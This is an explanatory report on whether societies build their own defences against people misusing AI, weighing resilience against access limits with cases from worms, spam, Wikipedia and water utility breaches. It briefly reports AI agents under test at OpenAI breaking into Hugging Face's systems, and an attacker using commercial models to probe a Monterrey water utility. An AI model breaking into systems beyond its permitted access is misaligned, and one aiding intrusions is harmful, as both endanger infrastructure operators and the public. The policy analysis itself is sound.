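# Protecting society from malicious actors during the transition to advanced AI

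## What the question is and the terms it needs

Protecting society from people who use artificial intelligence to do harm is a problem in AI governance, with roots in computer security, policing and public health. Advanced AI gives criminals, terrorists and hostile states new means of attack, and it gives hospitals, banks, software companies and governments new means of defence, often through the same model. Few people who work on the problem dispute this. They disagree about the period when attackers already have a new tool and defenders are still working out how to respond.

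Some people expect a healthy society to cope with malicious actors who use AI much as it has coped with burglars and computer viruses, with the people at risk noticing the threat and protecting themselves out of self-interest. Others reply that such defences take time to build, that AI may advance too quickly for them to be ready, and that somebody has to hold the threat back until they are. The question is therefore whether healthy social and technical systems develop their own defences against people who mean harm and, if they do, why they might still need outside help while AI advances.

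### The terms

A malicious actor is a person, group or state that intends harm and uses AI to cause it. This intent distinguishes the subject from accidents and from the problem of AI systems that act against their operators' wishes. It also makes defence harder, because an attacker who meets an obstacle looks for a way around it.

An internal defence is a protection that the members or victims of a system build voluntarily, for their own reasons. For example, a company may teach its staff to spot fraudulent emails because fraud costs it money. An external safeguard comes from outside the system under attack. Examples include laws, duties to screen customers, and limits on who may use a model. The label depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A federal rule about passwords is external to the water utility that must obey it, but internal if the system is the whole country defending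 itself against a foreign attacker.

The transition period runs from the first demonstration of a dangerous AI capability until defences against its wide use are in place. The adaptation buffer, a term from the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, is the time a capability takes to spread from the most advanced models to general availability. If the transition period is longer than the adaptation buffer, there is a gap during which the capability is widely available but the defences are not ready.

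Most real protections mix the internal and the external. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of road safety. Pedestrian deaths fell partly because pedestrians became more careful without being ordered to, and partly because governments set speed limits and ran safety campaigns. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay for general readers by one of the paper's co-authors, adds seatbelts, airbags and changed attitudes to drink-driving, and dates the fall in road deaths to around 1970, when the number of vehicles was still growing. The example supports the view that adaptation arises to some extent by itself but usually goes better with planning. Road safety is a slightly easier case than protection from malicious actors, though, because drivers do not study seatbelts in order to defeat them.

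Resilience is a society's capacity to adapt to attacks, absorb them and recover, though definitions vary. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, also includes the ability to resist a shock before it does damage. Against a cyberattack, a second proof of identity besides the password helps an organisation to resist, a network with sealed-off parts helps it to absorb the damage, offline backups help it to recover, and honest reporting of incidents helps everyone to adapt. Bernardi and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for the capacity to adapt, which they describe as a loop in which society identifies and assesses a risk, identifies and assesses possible responses, adopts the best ones, measures whether they work, and starts again.

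The length of a society's transition period depends largely on how fast it completes that loop, which can take a long time. Bernardi and colleagues note that decades passed between wide understanding of the harms of smoking and measures to reduce it. They warn that with AI, new problems may arrive faster than institutions can respond, and some damage may be permanent even if society is exposed to the risk only for a while.

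### From a capability to a harm

Bernardi and colleagues lay out a five-step causal chain to identify where someone could intervene. The first step is development, when somebody builds an AI capability. The second is diffusion, when the capability becomes available to various users. The third is use, in a way that could cause harm. The fourth is initial harm, which for a malicious user is the first success of the plan, such as when a criminal who has used a model to write convincing personal emails gets into a company's files. The fifth is impact, which is everything that follows from that success and might be measured in lives, money or damage to national security. If the company makes weapons and the criminal sells its designs to a hostile state, the impact can be far larger than the initial harm.

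Interventions made before a capability is developed and diffused change the capability itself or how it spreads. A developer can decline to build a model with a dangerous skill, or train the model to refuse certain requests. It can release the model in stages, or keep it on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse and close accounts. Bernardi and colleagues call these "capability-modifying interventions."

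Adaptation takes the capability and its spread as given, and changes other things in society so that the same AI does less damage. The authors compare it to climate policy, in which cutting emissions deals with the source and preparing for a warmer climate deals with what comes anyway. They divide it into three kinds:

- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly. It can deny attackers something they need, or it can threaten them with punishment. (Punishment itself comes after the crime, but the fear of it works beforehand, which is why it belongs here.)
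- Defence assumes that the attacker goes ahead, and lowers the chance or the extent of success.
- Remedy assumes that the attacker has had that first success, and reduces what follows from it.

The paper recommends adaptation alongside limits on capability. It argues against relying on limits alone because they become harder to maintain as training gets cheaper and more organisations can afford it, because people can remove or get around a model's safeguards, and because restricting a skill such as virology also hinders students and scientists fighting disease. Its lists of interventions are illustrations, and it doesn't claim that any particular one works.

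### A break-in at a water utility

Suppose a criminal group wants to extort money from a city and uses an AI model to break into the city's water utility. The initial harm here is that the group gains control of the pumps.

| Step | What happens | One possible intervention | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems | Test the model for this skill and train it to refuse help with break-ins | The developer |
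| Diffusion | The group obtains access to the model | Release the model in stages and close accounts that show signs of criminal use | The developer |
| Use | The group turns the model on the utility | Agree with other countries to trace and prosecute such groups | Governments, police and courts |
| Initial harm | The group takes control of the pumps | Take the pump controllers off the public internet and replace their factory passwords | The utility |
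| Impact | Homes and hospitals lose their water | Keep staff ready to run the pumps by hand | The utility |

In this example, the developer and the courts are outside the utility, while the utility itself changes the passwords and operates the pumps manually. A legislature could make the password change compulsory, which would turn an internal defence into an external safeguard even though the technical measure stayed the same. The chain sorts protections by where they act, while whether they are internal or external depends on who acts and why.

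Something close to the example has already happened. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes a January 2026 intrusion at the water utility serving greater Monterrey, Mexico, part of a larger campaign against Mexican government organisations. The unidentified attacker used commercial AI products, relying on Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to process what the attack collected. After the attacker got into the office network, Claude identified a server that linked the offices to the systems running the water supply and rated it a valuable target, although the attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment. Attempts to get past the server's login failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems.

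Capability and access were no obstacle in this case because the attacker used products on general sale, and any safeguards the developers had did not stop the misuse. OpenAI said in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* that it had banned the accounts involved, an intervention at the diffusion step that could only follow the misuse. The company added that analysing large amounts of data, as its model had done, can equally help a security team respond to an attack. The initial harm occurred if it is defined as entry to the office network, but not if it is defined as control of the water supply. Bernardi and colleagues advise defining the initial harm first and working out the other steps from there.

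So an ordinary login on the utility's own premises withstood an attacker who had AI help. It would be unwise to conclude much from one incident, and Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, draws the opposite lesson, that prevention alone is becoming less effective and utilities must also be able to detect an intruder. Its analysts found no new techniques in the attack, but with AI the attacker had tools ready within hours that would once have taken days or weeks to write. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* passed the warning to its member utilities and urged them to put early detection and response first ("OT" is operational technology, the equipment that runs physical machinery). This is a very clear example of internal defence, because members of an industry were warning each other.

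It is less clear how many utilities can act on such a warning. *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, a newsletter article by Hammer that draws on agency records, cites a May 2024 finding by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Over 70 percent of the water systems the agency had inspected since the previous September were violating basic federal cybersecurity requirements, and some had never changed a default password. The inspected systems may not be typical, but the figure is awkward for both sides of the debate, because the utilities had not protected themselves and the federal requirements had not made them do it. America has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small and without an IT department. The article is more encouraging about remedy. When attackers took over a controller at a pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, in 2023, the operators disconnected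 it and ran the station by hand.

Attacks on American water systems increased in the summer of 2026. AJC's *Georgia water systems were hacked. Were minicomputers the way in?* (2026) reports breaches at two utilities, one of which was investigating a temporary loss of service as a possible cyberattack. On 30 July the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had urged operators to take exposed controllers off the internet. Sabin's *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (2026) links the wider wave of attacks on utilities to AI, though AJC doesn't mention AI in the Georgia cases. Weak passwords and exposed machines were a problem long before AI.

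The proposals that followed show that outside help does not have to mean compulsion. Jones (2026), in *What we know so far about the hacking campaign*, reports calls for minimum security standards, more money and shared intelligence. In *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky ask for stronger defences at large utilities and hands-on help for small ones, with federal support for both. A minimum standard is an external safeguard, while money, intelligence and hands-on help strengthen the internal defences of utilities that want to protect themselves but cannot afford to. Organisations may also do too little because, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues observe, the benefits of resilience spread across society, so an organisation that pays for it captures only part of them.

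### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported in February 2026, using evidence from before December 2025, that criminal groups and attackers with links to states were actively using general-purpose AI, and that it remained uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it. By July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) was more urgent. It came out of a May meeting with participants from 13 countries, and described a broad expectation among scientists that the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, would spread and cause disruption within months. It estimated that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, were 3 to 12 months behind the most capable models. The 2025 edition had divided safety research into risk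 assessment, development and control. The 2026 edition adds societal resilience as a fourth area, on the ground that growing incidents of misuse and malfunction "show that harm prevention efforts alone are insufficient".

The change concerns what researchers should study, and not every contributor agreed on how to rank the priorities. It does not show that resilience can protect society well enough. Bengio, Clare and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against harms from AI, and they took their examples from threats that did not involve AI.

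## The case that societies and networks grow their own defences

Because little direct evidence exists on how societies cope with AI-assisted attacks, people who trust in internal defence argue mostly from history. They argue that defences grow out of victims' responses, without anyone having to plan them or predict the attack. Suppose a builders' merchant pays $40,000 to a fraudster who sent a convincing invoice in a supplier's name. The owner then starts telephoning her suppliers before paying into any new account. She tells her bank and her trade association, and some of the other members take up the habit without having lost anything themselves. If enough firms lose money this way, a software company will find it worthwhile to sell a tool that flags changed account details, and insurers will start asking about payment checks before they write a policy.

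Defences of this sort have some advantages over centrally provided protection. The people who build them know their own premises and can tell an odd request from a routine one. They tend to put their effort where attacks have caused losses, and a criminal who learns to beat one firm's precautions may meet different ones at the next. Many of these precautions also work whatever tool the attacker used, which matters a lot for AI. For example, a phone call to the supplier exposes a forged invoice whether a person or a language model wrote it.

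People who hold this view can admit that the first victims suffer. They claim that the losses stay small enough for everyone else to learn from them, and that others learn soon enough for it to help.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's version

The best-known application of this idea to AI comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools that people control. They expect AI's effects to arrive gradually, because companies have to turn models into products, customers have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to change around them. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that this would take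 decades rather than months or years.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects both Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast that advanced AI will diffuse slowly and the idea that strict "speed limits" hold back its progress. But even if they were right about slow diffusion, it would offer little protection against malicious actors. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their case about misuse therefore rests on society's ability to build resilience and on the offence-defence balance, which is how much easier or cheaper it is to attack than to defend with the same technology.

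Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the main protections against misuse should be downstream of the model, at the points an attack has to pass through. A model has no way to distinguish a request for a persuasive email that will sell shoes from a request for one that will steal passwords, because the difference lies in what the user does next. They conclude that training models to refuse bad requests makes misuse somewhat harder for casual troublemakers but will always be too brittle to be the main protection. For a fraudulent email, the downstream protections include the spam filter, the browser's warning about a fake login page and the second proof of identity that makes a stolen password useless. Most of these protections already exist, and defenders would adapt and strengthen them.

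Their favourite precedent is the automated search for software flaws. One such tool, a fuzzer, feeds a program malformed inputs until it fails. For years these tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them, including criminals. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in the May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that defenders had the same tools and better access to the systems under test, and that the tools became a standard part of defence without extraordinary action by governments. By "extraordinary" they mean action that responds to anticipated harm, burdens people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification they want for it.

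Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which they consider brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. If a cheaper way to train models broke the limits on access, a society that had relied on those limits would face the attacks unprepared. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan argues that nonproliferation makes catastrophic risks worse because the shocks are much more sudden when they come. This is a good argument for starting on resilience early, but a weaker one against holding a capability back for a few months while that work goes on. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that restricting access might help in the short run.

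Narayanan and Kapoor write that the transition will not be smooth by default and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. They want experts to use AI to attack these organisations' systems and report what they find (known as red-teaming), and they want rewards for people who report flaws. They also want government to fund the work, build early warning systems and spread information quickly. For biology, they want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. In this report's terms, a duty to screen orders is an external safeguard, though Narayanan and Kapoor class it as resilience. They agree with people who believe in internal defences mainly about where protection should sit, and much less about whether it needs outside help. They say governments have neglected resilience because it needs many agencies and legislators to work together, which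 the US federal government does badly, whereas restricting a few AI companies needs only the executive branch.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor extended the role of resilience from catastrophes to more diffuse harms, arguing that institutions would have to react nimbly to effects nobody could foresee. They revised their views more substantially in September 2026. That summer, AI agents being tested at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No malicious person directed the agents, but the break-in showed what such agents could do. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had paid too little attention to the risks of developing and testing models, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also wrote that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking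 in particular, because they had given too little weight to its "jaggedness", meaning that it is excellent at some tasks and poor at others. They now consider it plausible that AI agents will upset the offence-defence balance in cybersecurity, and think the evidence justifies urgent action.

They stand by other parts of the framework. In their view, the incidents supported their expectation that dangerous behaviour becomes widely known while it is still far from causing serious harm. They also hold that neither training a model to behave nor supervising it protects anyone from a malicious user, so downstream defences remain as important as before.

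The admission about basic precautions weakens the case that defences grow on their own. OpenAI had money, expertise and a strong interest in containing its own agents, yet it did not use known techniques that, by Narayanan and Kapoor's account, would have prevented the break-in. If self-interest did not produce the defence there, there is reason to doubt that it will in a rural hospital.

### Fire and electricity

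The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, makes a related case from the history of fire and electricity in Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*. It recalls that fires burned down cities until societies developed fire-resistant materials, hydrants, professional fire departments and building codes. After Thomas Edison's Pearl Street station began to light Manhattan in 1882, fires and electrocutions followed, and some cities debated whether to abandon electricity. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, independent testing and a national code eventually made it safe enough for a child to flip a switch.

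The history of electrical safety fits the internal account fairly well. Insurers had to pay for the fires, so Chicago's fire insurers backed a testing bureau that opened in 1894 and later became Underwriters Laboratories. Insurers, engineers and other trades agreed on the first National Electrical Code in 1897, fifteen years after the Pearl Street power station opened in New York. Local governments then wrote the code into law, because a landlord who saves money on wiring also puts the neighbours at risk.

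Zaremba's own lesson is fairly interventionist. He writes that resilience to fire took millennia and resilience to electricity took decades, while AI is moving in a matter of years, and adds, "No general purpose technology ever made itself safe." When he wrote, the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for resilience, and in cybersecurity it plans to concentrate on organisations that cannot afford their own AI-based defences. As an AI developer's parent body, the foundation has an obvious interest in the idea that society should adapt to AI, but this does not make the history wrong. However, as with road safety, nobody was trying to defeat the protections against fire and electricity, so evidence about defence against malicious actors has to come from cases where people were attacking.

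### Groups that can punish their members

Defence is often a public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it whether or not they contributed. Companies help their competitors when they report attacks and endanger them when they leave infected machines running. Economists have used laboratory games to study whether people will maintain a public good when no authority forces them to.

Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter ran one of the best-known experiments, which they published as *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002). They put 240 students into groups of four and gave each student 20 money units per round. Each could keep the money or put some of it into a common project, and every unit in the project paid 0.4 units to each of the four members. A student who contributed *c* when the whole group contributed *C* therefore earned:

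20 − *c* + 0.4 × *C*

Each student earned 32 units if all four contributed everything, and 20 if nobody contributed anything. But a student who kept everything while the other three contributed in full would earn 44, and the others would earn 24 each. Contributing a unit always cost the giver 0.6 units, so a purely selfish player would contribute nothing.

In half of the twelve rounds, students could also see what the others had contributed and pay to punish them. One unit spent on punishment took three units from its target. Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups every round so that no two students met twice, and a punisher could therefore never gain from the target's better behaviour later. Even so, about 84 percent of students punished at least once, and roughly three-quarters of the punishments went from someone who had contributed more than average to someone who had contributed less.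 Nearly 78 percent of students contributed 15 units or more in the last round with punishment, while about 59 percent contributed nothing in the last round without it.

This is good evidence that victims will act at their own expense, even when the benefit goes to strangers. But the students had no say in whether punishment was available. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach gave people that choice in *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006). Their 84 participants played a similar game for 30 rounds, and before each round everyone chose between a group whose members could fine or reward one another and a group without sanctions. Only a little over a third chose sanctions at first. The sanctioning group initially did worse because its members spent money on fines, but then its contributions rose almost to the maximum while the other group's collapsed.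 By the end more than 90 percent of participants were in the sanctioning group, and many former free riders had started contributing once they joined it.

So people may come to prefer a system with enforcement after seeing the alternative, even if they dislike the idea at first. That was possible here because both systems ran side by side, everyone could compare the earnings, and moving was free. A country usually cannot run two versions of the internet and let its hospitals choose between them.

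*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008) reports the results that are hardest to reconcile with the optimistic view. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran the game with 1,120 participants in 16 cities, in groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. In some cities people mostly punished free riders, as in the earlier experiments. In others they also punished people who had contributed more than the punishers themselves, apparently often in revenge for earlier fines. With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 18 units out of 20 in Boston to less than 6 in Athens. People punished cooperators more often in societies with a weak rule of law and weak norms against behaviour such as tax evasion and fare dodging.

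The participants were mostly students and the link with the rule of law is a correlation, so we cannot conclude that better courts would have changed how people played. The correlation does suggest that informal enforcement works best where formal institutions already work, which makes it harder to treat the two as substitutes. The experiments are better evidence about whether defenders will do their share, for instance by fixing their machines and reporting attacks, than about whether they can deter attackers. A fine can change a free rider's mind because he wants to earn more and stays in the group, but the group cannot fine an extortionist in another country who does not belong to it.

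### Shared pastures and canals

Outside the laboratory, groups also have to put time or money into monitoring their members. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared communities that share a limited resource. Her successful cases included mountain pastures in Switzerland, village forests in Japan and irrigation canals in Spain and the Philippines. All of their institutions had lasted more than a hundred years. Ostrom identified eight features that the long-lived institutions tended to share, two of which concern enforcement. The people who monitor the resource are users themselves or answer to the users, and sanctions are graduated, from mild for a first or minor offence to heavier for a serious or repeated one.

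Her examples show how communities rewarded people for monitoring. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade residents to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter, and the official who fined offenders kept half the money. In Japanese villages, the men who patrolled the common land could demand cash and saké from people they caught. Mild penalties make sense in these places because most offenders are neighbours who had a bad year, and a harsh first punishment could drive them out of an arrangement that depends on them. Repeat offenders could face heavier penalties, up to exclusion from the commons.

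Even these communities depended partly on outside governments. Another of Ostrom's eight features is that governments at least recognise the users' right to organise, and several of the failures she studied involved fishing grounds where users lacked that recognition or could not keep newcomers out. Her communities also had clear boundaries and could see who was taking water or grass. Firms that know each other can copy much of this, but the internet as a whole cannot, because an attacker can arrive from anywhere under a false name and graduated sanctions punish a first offence only lightly.

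### When Wikipedia's guard went missing

Wikipedia lets nearly anyone edit, including vandals, and still keeps most of its pages in order. Its software stores every earlier version of a page, so undoing vandalism takes about as little effort as committing it. Volunteers first checked recent changes by hand, then wrote tools that sorted suspicious edits for human reviewers, and later wrote bots that reversed obvious vandalism automatically. ClueBot NG, which uses machine learning to recognise vandalism, began running around the end of 2010, almost ten years after the site opened.

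The bot then broke down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. R. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker used the breakdowns as a natural experiment in *When the Levee Breaks* (2013). While the bot was down, bad edits stayed up almost twice as long before being reversed. A smaller share of the edits made in those periods was reversed quickly, but Wikipedia's slower layers of review, made up of people and other tools, eventually reversed the bad ones.

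Wikipedia's handling of vandalism is a very clear example of internal defence. Volunteers did the work without any law requiring it, and outside help amounted to little more than donations for the servers. The defences may also have driven away newcomers. But vandalism is unusually easy to deal with, because it happens constantly, does little lasting harm, and is mostly visible to anyone who looks. Wikipedia has done much worse with falsehoods that look respectable. An article about the "Bicholim conflict", a fictitious war in seventeenth-century Goa, survived from 2007 until the end of 2012, and for most of that time it carried the site's "good article" badge.

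### The Morris worm and the first response teams

The internet's defences developed under harsher conditions. On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to another. He seems to have meant it to measure the size of the network, but a mistake in the code made it copy itself far too often. The worm reached some 6,000 machines within hours, roughly a tenth of the internet, according to *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation.

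The worm's victims were the first to respond. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and other universities analysed its code, and within about twelve hours the Berkeley team had worked out steps to slow it down. They had trouble sharing these steps because many sites had disconnected from the network to protect themselves and could no longer receive email.

Outside help came within weeks, when the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which had paid for the network's forerunner, set up the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University to receive reports of attacks and pass on fixes. The centre could not compel anyone to act, but the government did use legal force against Morris, whom a jury convicted in 1990 under a federal law against computer intrusion.

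One coordination centre was not enough for a commercial internet. The Foundation for American Innovation essay draws on research by Rebecca Slayton and Brian Clarke, who studied incident response between 1989 and 2005 and concluded that the hard problem was trust rather than technology. The people who fought the worm in 1988 largely knew each other, but this informal "old-boy network" became harder to scale as strangers and companies came online. The technical response to the worm took a day or two, but replacing the informal network and making such responses routine took about 15 years of tedious work on institutions and standards, until the early 2000s. One of these standards, RFC 2350, sets out what a response team should publish about itself, so that a victim in another country knows whom to call and what to expect.

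### Microsoft and the worms of 2001 to 2003

By then the worms were much worse. In July 2001 Code Red infected about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours through a flaw in Microsoft's web server. Nimda followed in September. In January 2003 Slammer, which attacked Microsoft's database software, doubled in number every 8.5 seconds in its first minute and reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Blaster infected home and office computers running Windows that August.

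In each of these cases, Microsoft had already published a fix for the flaws that mattered most. The fix for Code Red was a month old, and the fix for Slammer was six months old. Administrators had not installed them because they had not heard about them, had no time, or feared that the update would break something else. Knowledge of the danger had spread well enough by the standards of 1988, but hundreds of thousands of machines remained unpatched.

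Microsoft itself changed. After Nimda, the consultancy Gartner advised companies hit by both Code Red and Nimda to start looking for alternatives to Microsoft's web server. In January 2002 Bill Gates told all employees in a memo that security should come before new features, and the Windows division then paused most other development for about two months to train its staff and search its code for flaws. The company moved to monthly security updates in 2003. In August 2004 it released Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, which turned on a firewall by default and pushed users towards automatic updates, so that people could have a reasonably safe computer without knowing anything about worms.

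No law required Microsoft to do any of this. It acted mainly because customers were angry and might leave, which makes this one of the best examples for the view that healthy systems defend themselves. But Service Pack 2 came three years after Code Red and nearly 16 years after the Morris worm. During that time Microsoft became one of the richest companies in the world while shipping insecure software, so market pressure was plainly slow to work.

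Narayanan and Kapoor use this period as evidence for resilience. They credit better browsers and operating systems, automated testing, faster updates and "bug bounties", which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. They note that nobody restricted access to computers. But they concede that the balance between attackers and defenders was for a while "completely upset", so that 15-year-olds could take down major shopping sites. They also accept that government action could plausibly have reduced the harm.

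The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid review by experts, covers the same history but gives more weight to institutions. Serious incidents led to safer ways of writing software and to a security profession, but also to regulation, reporting requirements and cyber insurance. An early reporting requirement is the California law, in force from July 2003, that obliges organisations to tell residents when someone has stolen their personal data. Before such laws, a company could keep a theft secret, and the victims, who had the strongest reason to demand better security, never learned of it. The review concludes that weaknesses can persist for a long time when capability advances faster than security, and that closing the gap requires the right incentives. It adds that the United States now depends far more on its networks than it did 25 years ago.

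### Spam and the three banks

Spam shows that a system can defend itself vigorously in one place and hardly at all in another. Mass advertising became a nuisance on the internet in the mid-1990s. Mail providers had to pay to carry and store it, and their customers complained, so the people who ran the network built defences. By 1997 volunteers were publishing blocklists of machines that sent spam. After 2002, wider use was made of filters that learn from examples which words mark an unwanted message. Within roughly a decade many users saw little of the spam sent to them, although the volume kept growing.

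External measures had a mixed record. The US Congress passed a law against deceptive commercial email in 2003, but spammers who already used hijacked computers and false names had little reason to obey it. In November 2008, McColo's internet providers cut off the Californian hosting company after security researchers and a journalist presented evidence against it. Worldwide spam fell by well over half almost overnight, but recovered within months, once the spammers found other hosts.

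Kirill Levchenko and co-authors asked where the spam business was harder to rebuild. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), they collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months and traced everything a spammer needs to make a sale, from the domain name and web host to payment and delivery. They then tried to buy the goods. Of 120 orders for pharmaceuticals, fake luxury goods and pirated software, 76 received authorisation from the card network and 56 went through to final payment. The bank that had issued their cards helped them identify which banks had taken the money. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

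A spammer can replace a domain name in minutes for a few dollars, but finding a new bank willing to process card payments for counterfeit pills takes much longer, and few banks want the business. Levchenko and co-authors suggested that customers' banks could refuse to settle such payments. Trademark owners and card networks soon pressured the sellers' banks instead. *Priceless* (2012), a follow-up study by Damon McCoy and colleagues, found that persistent complaints closed merchant accounts and seriously damaged several of the sales networks.

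It had taken well over fifteen years to get there. The mail providers suffered from spam and could filter it, so they did. The banks could have stopped the sales but earned fees from them, and most victims had no idea which banks were involved. It took academics with a research budget to connect the two. (Whether difficulty in turning crime into money also limits AI-assisted attackers is a separate dispute.)

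### When internal defences appear

The cases differ in ways that help to explain where defences grew and where they did not.

| Threat | How often it strikes | Can victims recover? | Do they notice? | Do those able to act bear the cost? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vandalism on Wikipedia | All day | Yes, within seconds | Usually | Yes, the editors care about the pages | Strong defences, improved over ten years |
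| Spam in the inbox | All day | Yes | Yes | Yes, mail providers pay for it | Good filters in about a decade |
| Payments for spam goods | All day | Yes | Not who handles the money | No, the banks earned fees | Little defence until outsiders found the banks |
| Worms on Windows | Several times between 2001 and 2003 | Yes, at some expense | Yes | Only once customers threatened to leave | Major changes in three years |
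| Intrusions at water utilities | Rarely for any one utility | So far, mostly by running pumps by hand | Not always | Only in part | Weak, with default passwords still in use |

Societies and networks develop their own defences when attacks are frequent, survivable and visible, and when the people who can act against them bear the losses. Suppose fraudulent emails cost a hospital $10,000 each and succeed 20 times a year. Training that halves the number saves the hospital $100,000 a year, and it will know within a year or two whether the training works. Now suppose the hospital also faces an attack that happens once in 50 years and does $100 million of damage, a tenth of it to the hospital and the rest to patients and neighbouring hospitals. The hospital's average loss is still $200,000 a year, so a measure that halves the risk saves it $100,000 a year, but saves society as a whole $1 million.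 If the measure costs $300,000 a year, the hospital would lose money by adopting it, even though society would gain far more than that. The hospital would also be unable to learn from experience whether the measure works, because such attacks are so rare.

Whether a loss is survivable depends partly on its scale. A firm that goes bankrupt learns nothing, but its competitors can learn from its bankruptcy. An attack that harms everyone at once leaves no unharmed group to learn from it. Visibility matters because people cannot respond to a loss they have not noticed or cannot trace, as with the stolen data before 2003 and the invented war in Goa.

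If a threat from AI resembles invoice fraud, the four conditions give good reason to expect victims to handle much of it, but not to expect them to do so quickly. Microsoft's three years were fast, since most of the other cases took ten years or longer. The Singapore Consensus estimates that open-weight models trail the best ones by at most a year. AI may speed up the defenders' work too, but a better flaw-finding tool does little for the slow parts of this history, which were persuading strangers to trust each other, getting administrators to install an existing fix and finding out who profited.

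Outsiders can also supply a condition that a society or network needs to defend itself, without taking over the defence. A reporting law makes attacks visible, and liability makes someone who can act bear the cost. For attacks that are too rare or too destructive to learn from, the nearest substitute is red-teaming, which Narayanan and Kapoor want for hospitals and power grids. A friendly team can break in every few months, do no damage, and tell the staff exactly how it got in.

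## The case for external safeguards, for a time or for good

A friendly team that breaks into a hospital's network can show the staff what to fix, but a real attacker may get in before they fix it. The case for external safeguards starts from this risk. Some advocates would limit access to dangerous AI for a few months or years while society builds its defences. Others think a few capabilities are so destructive that they should never be easy to get, and want safeguards with no planned end.

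### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), accepts most of the usual argument for strict limits. She agrees that advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new bioweapon, that some people will try, that society can't yet reliably stop them, and that a single success could be catastrophic. But she doesn't think society should respond by trying to prevent any spread of such AI.

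Toner's reason is that once somebody has reached a given level of performance, the cost of matching it falls quickly. This happens even though the best model costs more to train each year, as developers keep using more computing power. She writes that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop just a couple of years later.

Policies can target either the frontier, meaning the most capable systems at the time, or a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice hack the US power grid. A regulator can cover the frontier by watching a handful of companies with enormous data centres, but containing a fixed capability requires watching more people every year, because more people can afford it. Misuse mostly involves fixed capabilities, since a terrorist who can make smallpox with a three-year-old model doesn't need the newest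 one.

Some simple arithmetic shows why limits of this kind wear out. Suppose a model with a dangerous skill first costs *C* to train, an attacker has a budget of *B*, and the cost is divided by *k* every year. The attacker can afford the model after this many years:

log(*C* / *B*) / log(*k*)

If the model costs $100 million, the attacker has $1 million and the cost falls to a third each year, the answer is a little over four years. A policy that made training ten times as expensive for the attacker would add about two years. To gain another two years, the policy would have to make it ten times as expensive again. (These figures are invented, and a real attacker would probably download a model that somebody else had trained, which could happen much sooner.)

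Toner compares this with nuclear weapons. Governments can control enriched uranium because it is hard to make and a bomb needs a lot of it. If the amount needed kept shrinking, inspectors would eventually have to investigate anyone with a large plot of land, since soil naturally contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective.

She therefore wants society to use the adaptation buffer to build defences, since defenders already know what attackers will soon be able to do. For cyberattacks, she suggests helping critical infrastructure operators rework their security, building the best models' skills into defensive software before attackers gain those skills, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, her examples include stockpiling protective equipment and improving outbreak detection. She says she is not an expert in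 either field and offers the lists only as a sketch.

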